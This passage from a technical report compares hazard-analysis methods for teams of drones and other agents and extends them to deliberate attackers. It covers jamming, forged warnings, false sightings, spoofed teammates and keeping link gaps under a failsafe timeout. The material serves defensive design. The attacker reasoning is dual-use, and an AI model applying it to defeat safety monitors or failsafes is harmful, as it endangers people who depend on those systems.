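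One arrow runs from the assistant's recommendation to the controller's observation of it. The general failure mode is an output that the controller can't understand in time. Larwood and colleagues split this into two specific modes, a recommendation that makes no sense to the controller and one that takes too long to work out. They trace the effects forward to the controller's choice between the assistant's plan and the controller's own. A controller who has seen several confusing recommendations may stop reading them (disuse) or follow them without understanding them (misuse). They also trace the failure back to two possible causes, data at the edge of the design conditions and the unstable landing order.

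None of the six questions concerns understandability, so an analyst who kept strictly to them could miss the failure that the example follows furthest.

Step 5 also shows whether the agents along a path absorb a fault or make it worse. If the assistant's output flickers between two landing orders, a display that switches only when the new order is clearly better will steady it, but two unstable agents in a row may amplify the flicker.

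In this representation, the analyst applies guidewords where an arrow enters a lane. The six questions already cover much of what the guidewords would, but the analyst can add No and Part of, and can apply Late twice, once to the arrival of a message and once to the decision that follows. The method suits effects that an agent perceives but is weaker on turbulence, which moves drone 3 before the drone has observed anything. Larwood and colleagues also link only two loops, whereas five drones make ten pairs.

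### Control, influence and appreciation

*An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) sorts interactions by what an agent has the power to change. In this framework, each agent has a sphere of direct control. An agent controls what is inside its own sphere and influences what is outside its own sphere but inside another agent's. It also has to appreciate, or take into account, outside conditions that decide whether its control succeeds. AIC stands for appreciation, influence and control.

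Their example is a camera-based system that warns a pilot of other aircraft. The system controls its own forecast of where the other aircraft will go. It influences the pilot's decision by making the pilot more aware of the danger, but only the pilot can make that decision. It has to appreciate the position of the sun, which can spoil the camera's view. The analysis takes eight steps:

1. List the unsafe behaviour, here two aircraft on converging paths.
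2. Identify the systems that contribute to it.
3. State what each of them does that is unsafe, such as failing to detect the other aircraft.
4. State the primary purpose of each system, which stays fixed in every situation.
5. Ask what the system must influence to achieve that purpose.
6. Ask what it must control to exert that influence.
7. Ask what it must appreciate for the control to succeed.
8. Collect all the factors and count how often each one occurs in the analysis.

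The analysts return to earlier steps when a later one exposes a bad assumption. Al-Shareefy and colleagues first defined the warning system's purpose as detecting other aircraft. At step 5 they found this too narrow and changed it to helping the pilot appreciate whether the airspace is safe. This change led them to consider the pilot's decision-making, which became the most frequently mentioned of their 104 factors.

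Their use of that count is the least convincing part of the method. They treat the most-mentioned factors as the most influential and the least-mentioned as warning signs of surprises. But the count measures how the analysts wrote, and a factor may come up often because it is easy to discuss. The rule also does little to set priorities, because it singles out factors at both ends of the list.

The framework is more useful for encounters that nobody planned. In 2022 a food delivery robot in Los Angeles drove through a crime scene after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. The robot controlled its own movement and the cameraman controlled the tape, but neither had authority over the other. The robot influenced the cameraman just by arriving. An analyst who asks what other people can change might anticipate that someone would lift the tape.

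Guidewords apply to each of the three relations. With "No" influence, the pilot doesn't notice the warning. With "More" influence, the pilot relies on the warnings and stops looking out of the window. The guideword "Part of" suits appreciation, as when the system accounts for the sun but not for its reflection off snow.

### STPA's control structure

STPA's basic unit is a controller with authority over a process. The controller sends control actions to the process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. A drone that missed the helicopter warning has a wrong process model.

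The analyst joins these units into a diagram called a control structure, which places each unit above those it has authority over. Downward arrows show control actions, upward arrows show feedback, and sideways arrows show other information passed between equals. In the hillside search, the coordinator sits above the four drones, with commands to search a strip going down and position reports coming up.

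Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence with an example from aviation. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but has no authority over it. Control involves acting on purpose to reach a goal, usually with supervision and authority. It does not imply obedience, since a pilot may disregard an instruction when safety requires it. In STPA, air traffic control therefore controls the pilot, whereas under the AIC definitions it only influences the pilot, who operates the aircraft's controls. Analysts who combine the methods need to say which meaning of "control" they are using.

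After drawing the structure, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways. The braking examples come from Leveson and Thomas, and the other examples extend the hillside search.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | Coordinator's order to keep clear | Nearest guidewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking after landing | No order goes out as the helicopter approaches | No |
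| Provided when it causes a hazard | Braking during a normal take-off | The order sends a drone across its neighbour's path | As well as, Other than |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The order goes out after the helicopter has arrived | Early, Late, Before, After |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The order lapses while the helicopter is still there | Less, More |

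Each entry must state the circumstances, because braking is dangerous during take-off and essential during landing. Too much or too little braking belongs in the second row, since the brakes act but in the wrong amount. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the claim covers only the ways a given control action can be unsafe and does not guarantee that the analyst has drawn every controller.

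The control structure also doesn't usually show physical closeness, so two drones above the same ridge may have no arrow between them. STPA covers the danger of drones flying too close in the list of hazards that the analyst writes before drawing the structure. If this hazard is on the list, the analyst will look for control actions that could cause it.

Organisations can also exert influence without giving commands. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, studied US Air Force flight testing and added organisational influences to STPA, along with diagrams called Explicit-Influence Maps.

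### Several controllers at once

Each row in the table above covers one controller and one action, but a team can get into danger through a combination of actions that are harmless on their own. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) extend STPA to cover such combinations in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They first describe any interaction between controllers along seven dimensions.

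| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Types of controller | Humans, machines, or a human and a machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed motives or adversarial |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected |
| Exchange of information | Messages, observation only, or none, so that each must predict the other |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc |
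| Origin | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field |

Drone 2 and the news crew's drone, for instance, are peers with mixed motives that meet in the field and can only observe each other. Adversarial is one possible value for intent, but a real opponent needs analysis beyond that label.

Kopeikin and colleagues then list nine dynamics, which are things that collaborating controllers do. Three involve working together: coordinating sideways, keeping their process models in agreement, and closing one another's control loops, as when a drone with a failed camera steers by its neighbour's view. Four concern who may act: shared authority, transferred authority, changing authority and changing hierarchy. The other two are changes in who belongs to the team and in which members can communicate with each other. They sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found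 more complex interactions in systems not yet in service than in those already flying, but they caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

The analysis itself works through unsafe combinations of control actions. With two controllers and two possible actions, each controller either performs or does not perform each action, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Take two aircraft approaching each other at the same height, each with a collision-avoidance unit that can advise "climb" or "descend". The 16 combinations fall into five groups:

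| Advice from the two units | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One climbs and the other descends | 2 | The aircraft separate |
| Both climb, or both descend | 2 | The aircraft stay on a collision course |
| One gives clear advice and the other gives none | 4 | Separation depends on a single aircraft |
| Neither gives advice | 1 | The aircraft stay on a collision course |
| At least one tells its pilot to climb and descend at once | 7 | At least one pilot has contradictory advice |

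"Both climb" is a simple example of an emergent hazard. Each unit's advice would be right if the other unit had given the opposite advice, so an analyst who examines only one unit finds nothing wrong. Eight more cases concern the order of actions, such as one controller starting an action before the other has finished its own.

The guideword "Part of" fits these tables well, because they list separately each way in which some of the team acts and the rest does not. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five drones that can each take or not take two actions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis (2024) handles this growth with an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. He calls the full method STPA-Teaming. The analyst uses it to look for gaps in authority, where nobody acts, and for overlaps, transfers and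 mismatches. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to simulated swarms.

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst asks how it could happen. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example from an earlier study, in which a software planner proposes plans for a fleet of drones and a human operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan that no longer serves the mission. This could happen because the planner revises its plans so often that the operator is constantly reviewing them. The planner's pace then determines what the operator can do, even though the operator has authority over the planner.

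### Agentology

STPA needs a hierarchy in which one part of a system controls another. Many groups of AI systems have no such hierarchy. Darius and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, designed a diagram language called Agentology for groups that mix AI, ordinary software and people.

The analyst first gives each agent a symbol for its type. Deterministic agents, such as heating controllers, behave predictably, while probabilistic agents do not. Humans, who may be rational or irrational, have a separate symbol that also stands for groups. The analyst then connects the agents with lines whose style shows the type of influence. One style means that an agent informs another or delegates a task to it, a second means that they communicate or that one gives the other an assignment and expects a response, and a third means that they coordinate through a change in the environment. Other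 symbols mark what triggers the activity and what effects it produces.

A second kind of diagram shows processes. Solid arrows show the order in which they happen, and dashed arrows show feedback from later processes that can reinforce or inhibit earlier ones. Individual agents' activities go at the bottom and the behaviour of the whole group at the top, so a dashed arrow pointing down means that the group's behaviour is affecting its members.

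Darius and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns from web pages, some of which contain false statements produced by earlier models. If people correct the pages before the next round of training, the quality of both the web and the models can hold steady. If a program collects the pages unchecked, errors may build up with every round. The diagram of the unchecked case is the diagram of the corrected case with the guideword *No* applied to the human correction. Applying *Part of* instead gives an intermediate case, in which people correct the pages in only one language. Analysts can apply guidewords to any line, trigger or feedback arrow. On a feedback arrow, *Reverse* turns an inhibiting effect into a reinforcing one.

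The same notation can show drones crowding together. If each drone moves towards the ridge with the best radio reception, the crowd overloads the channel, reception gets worse, and the drones leave for another ridge. No drone has sent another a message about where to go. Such feedback is necessary for emergent behaviour but, as Darius and colleagues note, doesn't guarantee it, so a dashed arrow marks a place to investigate. Whether the drones settle or all keep moving from ridge to ridge depends on how quickly they react, which the diagram has no symbol for.

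Agentology is new, and its small examples illustrate the notation without testing whether it helps analysts find hazards. It is also weak at showing who is responsible, which is where STPA is strongest. The same line can mean "the helicopter is coming" or "you deal with the helicopter" unless the analyst adds a label.

### Choosing between them

| | Linked decision loops | Control, influence and appreciation | STPA with the extension for teams | Agentology |
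|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence without authority | Yes, if the receiver can observe it | Yes, this is its main subject | Yes, as feedback or a sideways arrow | Yes, but authority itself is unclear |
| Mutual influence | Yes, one pair at a time | Only if the analyst repeats the steps for each agent | Yes, including combinations of actions | Yes, with reinforcing and inhibiting feedback |
| Delay | Yes, at each stage of the loop | No | Yes, for actions and feedback | Order only, not duration |
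| Changing membership | Needs a new diagram | No | Yes, as one of the nine dynamics | Needs a new diagram |
| Agents outside the design | Only if the analyst adds a lane | Yes, through appreciation | Yes, as agents that meet in the field | Yes, as agents or triggers |

STPA with Kopeikin's extension is the most comprehensive option but takes the most work. That work is probably justified for a team with few agents and a clear chain of command. For agents that only share a road or a website, the control hierarchy may be mostly guesswork, and Agentology or a plain graph is easier to start with. AIC produces no diagram of its own in the aircraft study, but analysts can use its questions to find arrows for any of the other methods' diagrams.

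A plain graph can also keep the different analyses together. The analyst draws all the agents once, then expands an arrow into decision loops where timing is critical, or into a table of combinations where several agents act on the same space. If the team's membership changes, each phase needs its own graph. The hillside search might have one for normal searching, one for the helicopter's visit and one for the period after the coordinator fails. The change from one graph to the next also needs its own guidewords, because three drones may have accepted a new coordinator while the fourth still waits for the old one.

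### Influences that nobody drew

The main objection to all of these methods is that analysts can only draw arrows for influences they have already thought of. A neat diagram may make this worse, because readers may assume that two agents with no arrow between them don't influence each other.

One remedy is to put the 126 possible arrows in the hillside search into a grid and have the analyst write a reason in every cell that has no arrow. The cell for effects through the air between drones 2 and 3 then prompts the analyst to consider turbulence, even if nobody had thought of it before. The grid becomes tedious to fill in for larger teams (20 agents need 1,140 cells), and it has no cells for an agent missing from the list.

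Leveson and Thomas answer that the diagram doesn't have to be complete at the start. An analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one process, and the analysis then exposes what is missing. They derive feedback from responsibilities. For example, a brake controller that must prevent skids needs to receive the wheel speeds to detect skidding. Similarly, a coordinator that must clear the area needs information about which drones have moved, and if no arrow brings that information, the design has a gap. Mislabelled arrows also do little harm, because an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will find the same problem at the next step. This defence is good for influences that the team needs in order to work, but much weaker for influences that serve nobody's purpose, such as a ferry's effect on a car alarm.

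Asking varied questions helps with some of those. Larwood and colleagues argue that looking at one interaction through several lenses challenges assumptions the analyst did not know about, though they do not regard their lenses as exhaustive. Al-Shareefy and colleagues offer some evidence from an aircraft-detection system, whose surroundings an earlier team had described by weather, aircraft type, time of day and region. Applying the AIC questions added the sun's position relative to the camera, birds, drones, the distance and tilt of the other aircraft, and a possible hack of the detection threshold. A longer list is not necessarily better, and the comparison somewhat favours the method because the earlier team had analysed the problem only briefly.

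The boundary of the study is harder to deal with. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and they advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. That advice is sensible for people who have to fix what they find, but for a ferry operator it leaves a rental company's anti-theft device outside the study. A survey of the surroundings, like the one the Bristol group devised for robots, would at least list parked cars and prompt someone to ask how a moving deck affects them, though at least one participant would still have to know about the device.

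## How does an adversary change the analysis?

The rental cars' anti-theft devices disrupted Washington State's ferries by accident, and only when people happened to drive such cars aboard. An adversary who knew about the devices could have put one of those cars at the front of every ferry on the busiest day of the year.

An ordinary safety analysis starts from equipment failure or human error. *Consider the consequences* (Wyman, 2017) cites an argument that an attack invalidates this starting point. An attacker uses a trusted system's functions for a purpose its designers did not intend, and may bypass the safeguards or feed them false information.

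### When someone chooses the deviation

Suppose the coordinator in the hillside search can send the helicopter warning over two radios, and each radio fails in one search out of 100. If the failures are independent, both radios fail in one search out of 10,000, and a study group might reasonably set that case aside. Now suppose that in one search out of 100, someone who does not want the walker found jams both radios. The team then loses both in just over one search out of 100, about 100 times as often as before. This figure depends almost entirely on how often someone jams the radios, so making the radios more reliable would hardly change it.

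An adversary can deliberately cause failures and inputs that would be unlikely by chance. After disabling one of two radios, an adversary can look for the other, whereas a storm would disable both only by coincidence. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) warn in *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system* that an attack on a process plant can produce combinations of deviations that the safety study dismissed as unlikely. The exact shadow that makes a drone mistake a walker for a rock may almost never occur naturally, but Larwood and colleagues note that attacks on AI systems exploit this kind of instability.

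Past frequencies are a poor guide too. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to almost 225,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours by tripping circuit breakers and interfering with the system in other ways. Records of how often breakers trip by themselves would not have predicted this. In 2017 attackers reached the control system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and, according to Iaiani and colleagues, tried to set off a cascading explosion. A mistake in their own software stopped them. Thirty years without a successful attack on a plant does not prove that one is impossible.

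An adversary also responds to safeguards. Protecting one of two radio links halves the number of interruptions if lightning interrupts both equally often, but it may achieve nothing against an adversary who can jam either link and needs to jam only one. A safeguard can also become the means of attack. The order to keep clear of the helicopter prevents collisions, but a false order from an adversary would empty the strip where the walker is lying.

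Wyman recommends guarding a plant's process diagrams as carefully as its network diagrams, because an attacker must understand the process to cause physical damage. A completed hazard worksheet deserves at least as much care, since it lists the deviations, their consequences and the safeguards in one place.

### Guidewords for security

The simplest response is to keep the guidewords and change what they apply to. In *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004) start from use cases, which describe a system's services and are also used in HAZOP–UML. They apply guidewords to each actor's intent and capability, the steps of the service, and the conditions before and after it. They also examine each association, or link between an actor and a service. The examples below add a volunteer who can report sightings to the search team by phone.

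| Property | Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | More | The actor repeats an action or takes it to an extreme | The volunteer reports a hundred sightings and the drones check them all |
| Intent | As well as | The actor does something extra | The volunteer reports real sightings and also passes the search plan to an outsider |
| Intent | Other than | The actor uses the service for another purpose | The volunteer uses false sightings to keep drones away from one gully |
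| Capability | Part of | The actor lacks a specific ability | The volunteer can report a sighting but cannot withdraw it |
| Capability | As well as | The actor has an additional ability | The volunteer can also change other people's reports |
| Association | Other than | The wrong person has the link | Somebody else is using the volunteer's phone |

Some of these deviations can be innocent. A nervous volunteer may report a hundred sightings in good faith, so the analyst has to consider accidental and deliberate causes separately. An actor may also follow every rule and still have a harmful purpose, such as using permitted messages to signal someone outside.

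Srivatanakul and colleagues tried the method on an online shop with four services: browsing, registering, ordering and changing a password. They found gaps in the system's description. For example, the phrase "the system displays" did not mention the network connection that carried the page, so it left out the possibility that somebody might intercept or forge the page. They also concluded that a system has more actors than its designers think. None of their use cases included cleaners, who may have physical access to terminals and servers.

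The work was repetitive and slow. The three of them covered more together than one had alone, but they were testing their own method on one small example and did not measure how many threats it missed. They had rejected the guidewords of an earlier security version of HAZOP (2001) as too restricted to draw on the analysts' creativity.

Other methods do use specialised words. Biernath, Dürrwang and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for a combined Safety and Security Analysis based on Classic HAZOPs*, begin with a finished HAZOP of a chemical plant and apply security guidewords to the sensors, controllers and valves in each case. Their guidewords include:

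- Delay: information arrives too late to be useful.
- Denial: a service is unavailable.
- Trigger: someone activates a function without authority.
- Manipulation: someone changes the information.
- Resequencing: messages arrive in the wrong order, so that a pump receives "stop" before "slow down" and keeps running.

The procedure also prompts the analyst to consider simultaneous attacks, including cases where the team relies on the same safeguard against several dangers. The HAZOP checked that safeguard against one danger at a time. For example, the search team might have a clearing with room for one drone to make an emergency landing. The clearing is adequate if one drone's battery goes flat, but not if an adversary forces three drones down together.

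Consultants have also adapted which parts of a system they analyze. TÜV Rheinland's *CyHAZOP* starts with the whole business, then examines zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the communication channels between them). For a drone team, this would make the radio network a separate part on the worksheet.

### Motive, access and capability

An ordinary worksheet has a column for causes. When the cause may be a person, "radio fails" is not enough. Wyman's questions about attackers cover their motives (curiosity, ego, money, vandalism, terrorism or war), their capabilities and resources, and their access to the system, including whether they are insiders. One row for the hillside search might look like this:

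| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Other than + message: a false helicopter warning |
| Who could cause it | Someone who does not want the walker found |
| Motive | To delay the search of one gully |
| Access | Within radio range; no access to the drones |
| Capability | Can send a message that the drones accept as the coordinator's |
| Consequence | The drones leave the gully unsearched |
| Safeguard | The coordinator phones the helicopter crew to confirm |

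An attacker's motive affects which consequences matter. Iaiani and colleagues studied an offshore gas compression platform where production was worth $1.42 million a day. The platform normally had nobody on board, so they expected no injuries from any event, but damage to a compressor would stop production for about four weeks. An attacker who wanted to hurt the company without hurting people might choose to cause that damage, and a study that ranked outcomes only by injury would put it at the bottom.

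The adversary's access and capability help the group eliminate suggested deviations. For example, the person in the worksheet row cannot change the drones' software, so the group considers that deviation only for a different adversary, perhaps a maintenance worker. The group could wrongly rule out an attack if the adversary it imagines is too weak.

### How likely is an attack?

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves, but no comparable records show when a particular person will decide to attack a particular team. ISA, the International Society of Automation, treats likelihood as a combination of the system's vulnerabilities and the chance that somebody has the skills, resources and motivation to exploit them. It also allows for people who exploit a vulnerability by mistake. A group can discuss these factors, but scoring motivation still means judging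 a person, whose motivation can change suddenly.

Cyber process hazard analysis (cyber PHA, also known as cyber HAZOP) can avoid much of that guesswork. "Process hazard analysis" is the chemical industry's general name for HAZOP and similar studies. The group takes a finished study, looks for the worst consequences, and then, as ISA describes it, identifies any scenario in which the initiating event and every barrier are "hackable". In the version on ISA's blog, the steps are:

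1. Take one scenario from the original study.
2. Ask whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could cause it.
3. Ask whether that person could also defeat each safeguard.
4. If the cause or any safeguard is out of reach, move on to the next scenario.
5. If everything is within reach, set the required level of security according to the consequence.

The group does not consider how often the scenario might occur. If the required level is too demanding, the group can recommend a safeguard that no computer controls, which removes the scenario from the list.

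This test shows whether an attacker can reach a safeguard over the network, not whether the safeguard works well. In the refuelling worksheet, the pump ran dry because somebody had closed a hand valve. No computer can close that valve, so the scenario drops out at step 4, although a saboteur on deck could close it in seconds. In the hillside search, an attacker might block the helicopter warning and falsify the coordinator's list of acknowledgements, but could not interfere with the pilot's eyesight. That scenario also drops out, even though a pilot may easily miss a small drone against a hillside. The test also starts from the original study's scenarios, so any combination that the first group dismissed needs to be added back.

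Iaiani and colleagues deal with this last problem by running HAZOP in reverse. The analyst starts with a harmful event, such as a damaged compressor, and lists the physical mechanisms that could cause it, then works out which combinations of valves and motors an attacker would have to manipulate and which safeguards could still prevent the event. The method assumes that the attacker has already got past every computer defence, so it doesn't estimate likelihood, though its results can be used in methods that do.

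On the gas platform this produced 12 combinations, seven of which required the attacker to change only one component. None would be easy, because alarms or automatic shutdowns guarded against every combination, and disabling them all would probably take an insider's knowledge. But only three of the 12 also faced a purely physical safeguard, pressure relief valves, which an attacker cannot switch off remotely. These results come from one platform, but they give a group reason not to assume that a severe attack has to be complicated.

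### Three ways to include an adversary

Security guidewords treat the adversary as a cause of deviations, so "someone sends a false warning" goes in the same column as "the software sends a false warning". This takes little extra work because the group can reuse its existing worksheet, and it is systematic because the group asks the same questions about every message. It also suits cases where the response doesn't depend on the cause. For example, a drone that has lost its radio should fly home whether the problem is a jammer or a loose wire. The weakness is that the method doesn't capture an adversary's plan. The worksheet may list the false sighting and the lost radio on separate pages, without indicating that one person might want both.

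An analyst can instead put the adversary in the interaction graph as a node with its own goal. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on teams of reinforcement-learning agents, has a useful list of what the adversary's arrows might reach.

| What an opponent can disturb | Example in the hillside search |
|---|---|
| Observations | A drone has a false picture of the ground |
| Messages | The helicopter warning changes on its way |
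| Actions | A drone decides to turn left but turns right |
| Teammates | The drones accept messages from an outsider posing as one of them |
| Shared surroundings | Another aircraft's movements put the drones in a situation they handle badly |

The analyst writes down what the opponent wants, what it can observe and which of these things it can affect, then looks for sequences of steps that serve the opponent's goal. A false sighting alone wastes a few minutes. If it also draws the coordinator behind a ridge, the other drones may lose contact with it just as the helicopter arrives. An analyst who examines one arrow at a time would probably miss this, because each step looks minor.

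Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, builds adversaries into STPA. The analyst marks "manipulation points" on the control structure, writes a profile of each adversary, and turns the adversaries' possible actions into design requirements. Howard then puts the requirements into a formal model, a mathematical description that software can check for contradictions. Howard developed the method through two case studies. The smart meter study considered a fraudulent customer and an insider. The study of several drones included nation states, activist groups and curious individuals.

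The drone study also profiled "unintentional adversaries", which are not adversaries in the usual sense because they gain nothing from the team's failure. This category would include the news crew's drone. Howard leaves a direct comparison with other combined methods to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the profiles find more than a good set of security guidewords would. Trust between agents, which an outsider posing as a teammate would exploit, is also left to future work. A profile is limited by the analyst's idea of the opponent, so adding a node labelled "activist group" may not reveal anything the analyst would not have thought of anyway.

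The remaining option is to have a person play the adversary. The US Department of War's guide to the Cyber Table Top (DoW, 2026) describes an exercise similar to a wargame, in which an operational team tries to carry out a realistic mission while opposing forces try to stop it by attacking its computer systems. A leadership team also takes part. According to DoD's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*, published under the department's earlier name, the players discuss their moves, and analysts afterwards sort the resulting risks by their threat to the mission. A related training workshop, CISA's *Cyber Table Top Facilitator*, includes the system's users and teaches participants to think like a hacker.

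A human opponent can respond to a safeguard as soon as someone proposes it. If the search team decides to confirm each helicopter warning by phone, the opponent may ask who answers the phone and how they know who is calling, an exchange that no worksheet row contains. But the opponent can pursue only a few lines of attack in the time available, and if nobody raises a threat, there is no record of the omission, whereas a worksheet would have an empty row. The result also depends heavily on who plays the opponent. Someone from the design team may overlook the same threats as the team, and an outsider may spend time on attacks that the equipment makes impossible. Because the exercise is a discussion, somebody still has to test whether a promising attack would work.

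For most teams it makes sense to start with security guidewords, which give the broadest coverage for the least work, then add an adversary node wherever several deviations could serve the same goal. A live opponent is most useful on the few scenarios with the worst consequences, after the group has proposed safeguards for the opponent to attack.

### When safety and security measures conflict

Measures to prevent accidents and measures to stop attackers can undermine each other. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives a railway example in which shutting down a service under attack can also cut off information that signallers and train drivers need for safety. Staff then work around the missing service, which adds to their mental load and makes mistakes more likely. Encryption can cause similar problems if it slows communications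 or gives operators more to do.

Biernath and colleagues look for such conflicts by comparing every safety measure with every security measure in a grid. Each pair has one of four relationships:

| Relationship | Example in the hillside search |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Signed acknowledgements expose both missed warnings and forged replies |
| Antagonism | Drones reject any warning without a valid signature, including a genuine one with a damaged signature |
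| Conditional dependence | An emergency landing command is safe only if outsiders cannot send it |
| Independence | Propeller guards have no effect on the encryption of maps |

They advise putting measures that reinforce or depend on each other in place before those that weaken each other. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it does not settle what to do when two measures the team needs conflict.

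Dstl also paid a supplier to adapt a software tool that combines safety, security and human factors analysis, and to try it on an invented case, a phone application for tracking drone deliveries of ammunition, medicine and batteries to military units. In about a week the supplier produced 23 human factors and safety requirements and eight security requirements. One security requirement was for the drone system to erase sensitive data automatically if it is captured or shows signs of tampering. This keeps the data from an enemy, but a false alarm might erase information that soldiers still need to find their delivery.

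During the trial, experts in human factors and security sometimes disagreed about what words such as "risk" meant. Some requirements, including the one on erasing data and one on detecting false satellite navigation signals, applied to the drone system rather than the application and were outside the study's scope. Dstl recommends passing such findings to whoever is responsible for the wider system, because they may otherwise get lost. The advisory illustrates how conflicts arise, but it does not measure how common they are or whether the tool finds more of them than separate analyses would.

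Automatic safeguards raise a similar problem, since each new one may give an attacker another target. Iaiani and colleagues found the shutdown system to be the most critical part of the gas platform's controls, because an attacker who wanted to cause severe damage would usually have to manipulate it. A physical safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve, avoids this but may not exist for the hazard in question, and is hard to find for hazards that arise from communication between drones.

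For the helicopter warning, the designers might let the drones move aside for an unsigned message but require a signature before they land. A drone would then move out of the helicopter's way even if the warning's signature was damaged. An adversary could still interrupt the search with false warnings and repeat them until somebody switched the rule off. The designers have to decide which outcome is worse, and the worksheet should record that decision under both safety and security, so that a later change to one does not undo the other without anyone noticing.

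## What does an analysis of a small team look like?

The team, heights and timings in this example are invented. Drones A, B and C guard a storage yard at night. Each flies over its own sector, A at 40 metres, B at 50 and C at 60. They report to a ground station, G, where an operator watches their pictures and sends them orders. An intruder, X, wants to get into the yard unseen. X can interrupt radio links and create false sightings, for example with a heated dummy that looks like a person to a thermal camera. X cannot send the drones orders or change their software.

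Every second, each drone sends a heartbeat with its position and height to G and to the other two drones. The drones rely on these reports to avoid each other, because their cameras point at the ground. Each sector has its own route home, and the routes meet only above a shared landing pad.

### Counting the prompts

The analyst draws A, B, C, G and X as the nodes of an interaction graph. Each of the five can affect the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 directed interactions. The analyst applies the seven standard guidewords to three attributes of each interaction (content, timing and recipient). The worksheet therefore starts with 20 × 3 × 7 = 420 prompts.

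For n nodes, a attributes and g guidewords, the number of prompts is n(n − 1) · a · g. With three attributes and seven guidewords, five nodes give 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 prompts, and ten nodes give 10 × 9 × 3 × 7 = 1,890, which is four and a half times as many.

Many of the prompts are meaningless. Eight of the 20 arrows start or end at X, and they account for 168 prompts. The team doesn't want anything to pass along those arrows, so the guideword "No" describes success there. "Part of + recipient" is also meaningless for a single arrow, because one recipient has no parts.

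In the three robot trials of *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, analysts could interpret 4% to 42% of the message deviations. At those rates, the patrol team's 420 prompts would leave about 17 to 177 rows to analyze.

The formula also leaves out group messages, such as an order from G that reaches A and B but not C, so the analyst has to add rows for those by hand.

### Four rows of the worksheet

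| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No + content, A to B: B stops receiving A's heartbeat | X interrupts A's radio, or the radio fails | B cannot tell where A is; A's sector may have no guard | A flies home after ten seconds without a link; B leaves to cover A's sector after five seconds of silence | Test that B reaches A's sector within 20 seconds |
| More + content, X to A: A sees three people where there is one | X has set up two heated dummies | G sends B and C to check the dummies, which leaves their own sectors empty | The operator looks at the pictures | Send no more than one extra drone to check sightings |
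| Less + timing, C to G: a heartbeat arrives every four seconds instead of every second | The signal is weak, or X interrupts the link for three seconds in every four | G works from old positions; at 10 metres per second, C may be 40 metres from where G shows it | None, because the silence never lasts five seconds | Sound an alarm at G if more than ten heartbeats go missing in a minute |
| Part of + content, G to B: B receives its new sector but not its new height | X interrupts the link partway through the order, and B's software accepts incomplete orders | B enters the sector at its old height, which another drone may be using | B acknowledges the order | B rejects incomplete orders and repeats the sector and height in its acknowledgement |

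The Less row shows why it helps to list accidental and deliberate causes side by side. A weak signal loses heartbeats irregularly, so eventually five in a row will go missing and the cover rule will start. But an intruder who knows the five-second limit can keep every gap just under it all night, so that the rule never starts.

The No row contains the most dangerous fault in the design. A busy group would probably move on to the next row without noticing it, because the No row has two safeguards and a sensible test and looks the most complete of the four.

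### Two safe rules that are dangerous together

The two safeguards in the No row are automatic rules. Under the return rule, a drone that has had no link for ten seconds flies home at 50 metres, high enough to clear a 45-metre mast near the landing pad. A drone already above 50 metres keeps its height. Under the cover rule, a drone that has heard nothing from a neighbour for five seconds also patrols that neighbour's sector, staying at its usual height.

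Real designs contain both. ArduPilot is open-source software that flies many small drones. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, its link-loss rule triggers by default after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station, and the operator can set the drone to return or land. In *Resilient Coverage* (2019), a central controller assumes that a robot has failed if its heartbeat does not arrive within a set time, then moves the robot's neighbours to fill the gap. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a design for search and rescue. A drone that loses contact with the swarm returns to base, and the remaining drones divide up its search area.

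Each of the patrol team's rules is safe without the other. If the drones have only the return rule, A flies home through a sector that no other drone is using. If they have only the cover rule, A keeps patrolling at 40 metres after going silent, and B arrives at 50 metres. When both rules apply, interrupting A's link leads to the following sequence.

| Second | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X interrupts its link | Receives A's last heartbeat |
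| 5 | Still patrols at 40 metres | Leaves to cover A's sector |
| 10 | Starts home, climbing at 2 metres per second | On its way |
| 15 | Reaches 50 metres and heads for the landing pad | On its way |
| 20 | Still in its sector at 50 metres | Enters A's sector at 50 metres |
| 30 | Leaves its sector | Patrols the sector |

From second 20 to second 30, both drones are in the same sector at the same height, and their paths can cross. Neither receives the other's position, because the interruption that triggered the rules also stopped the reports that keep the drones apart.

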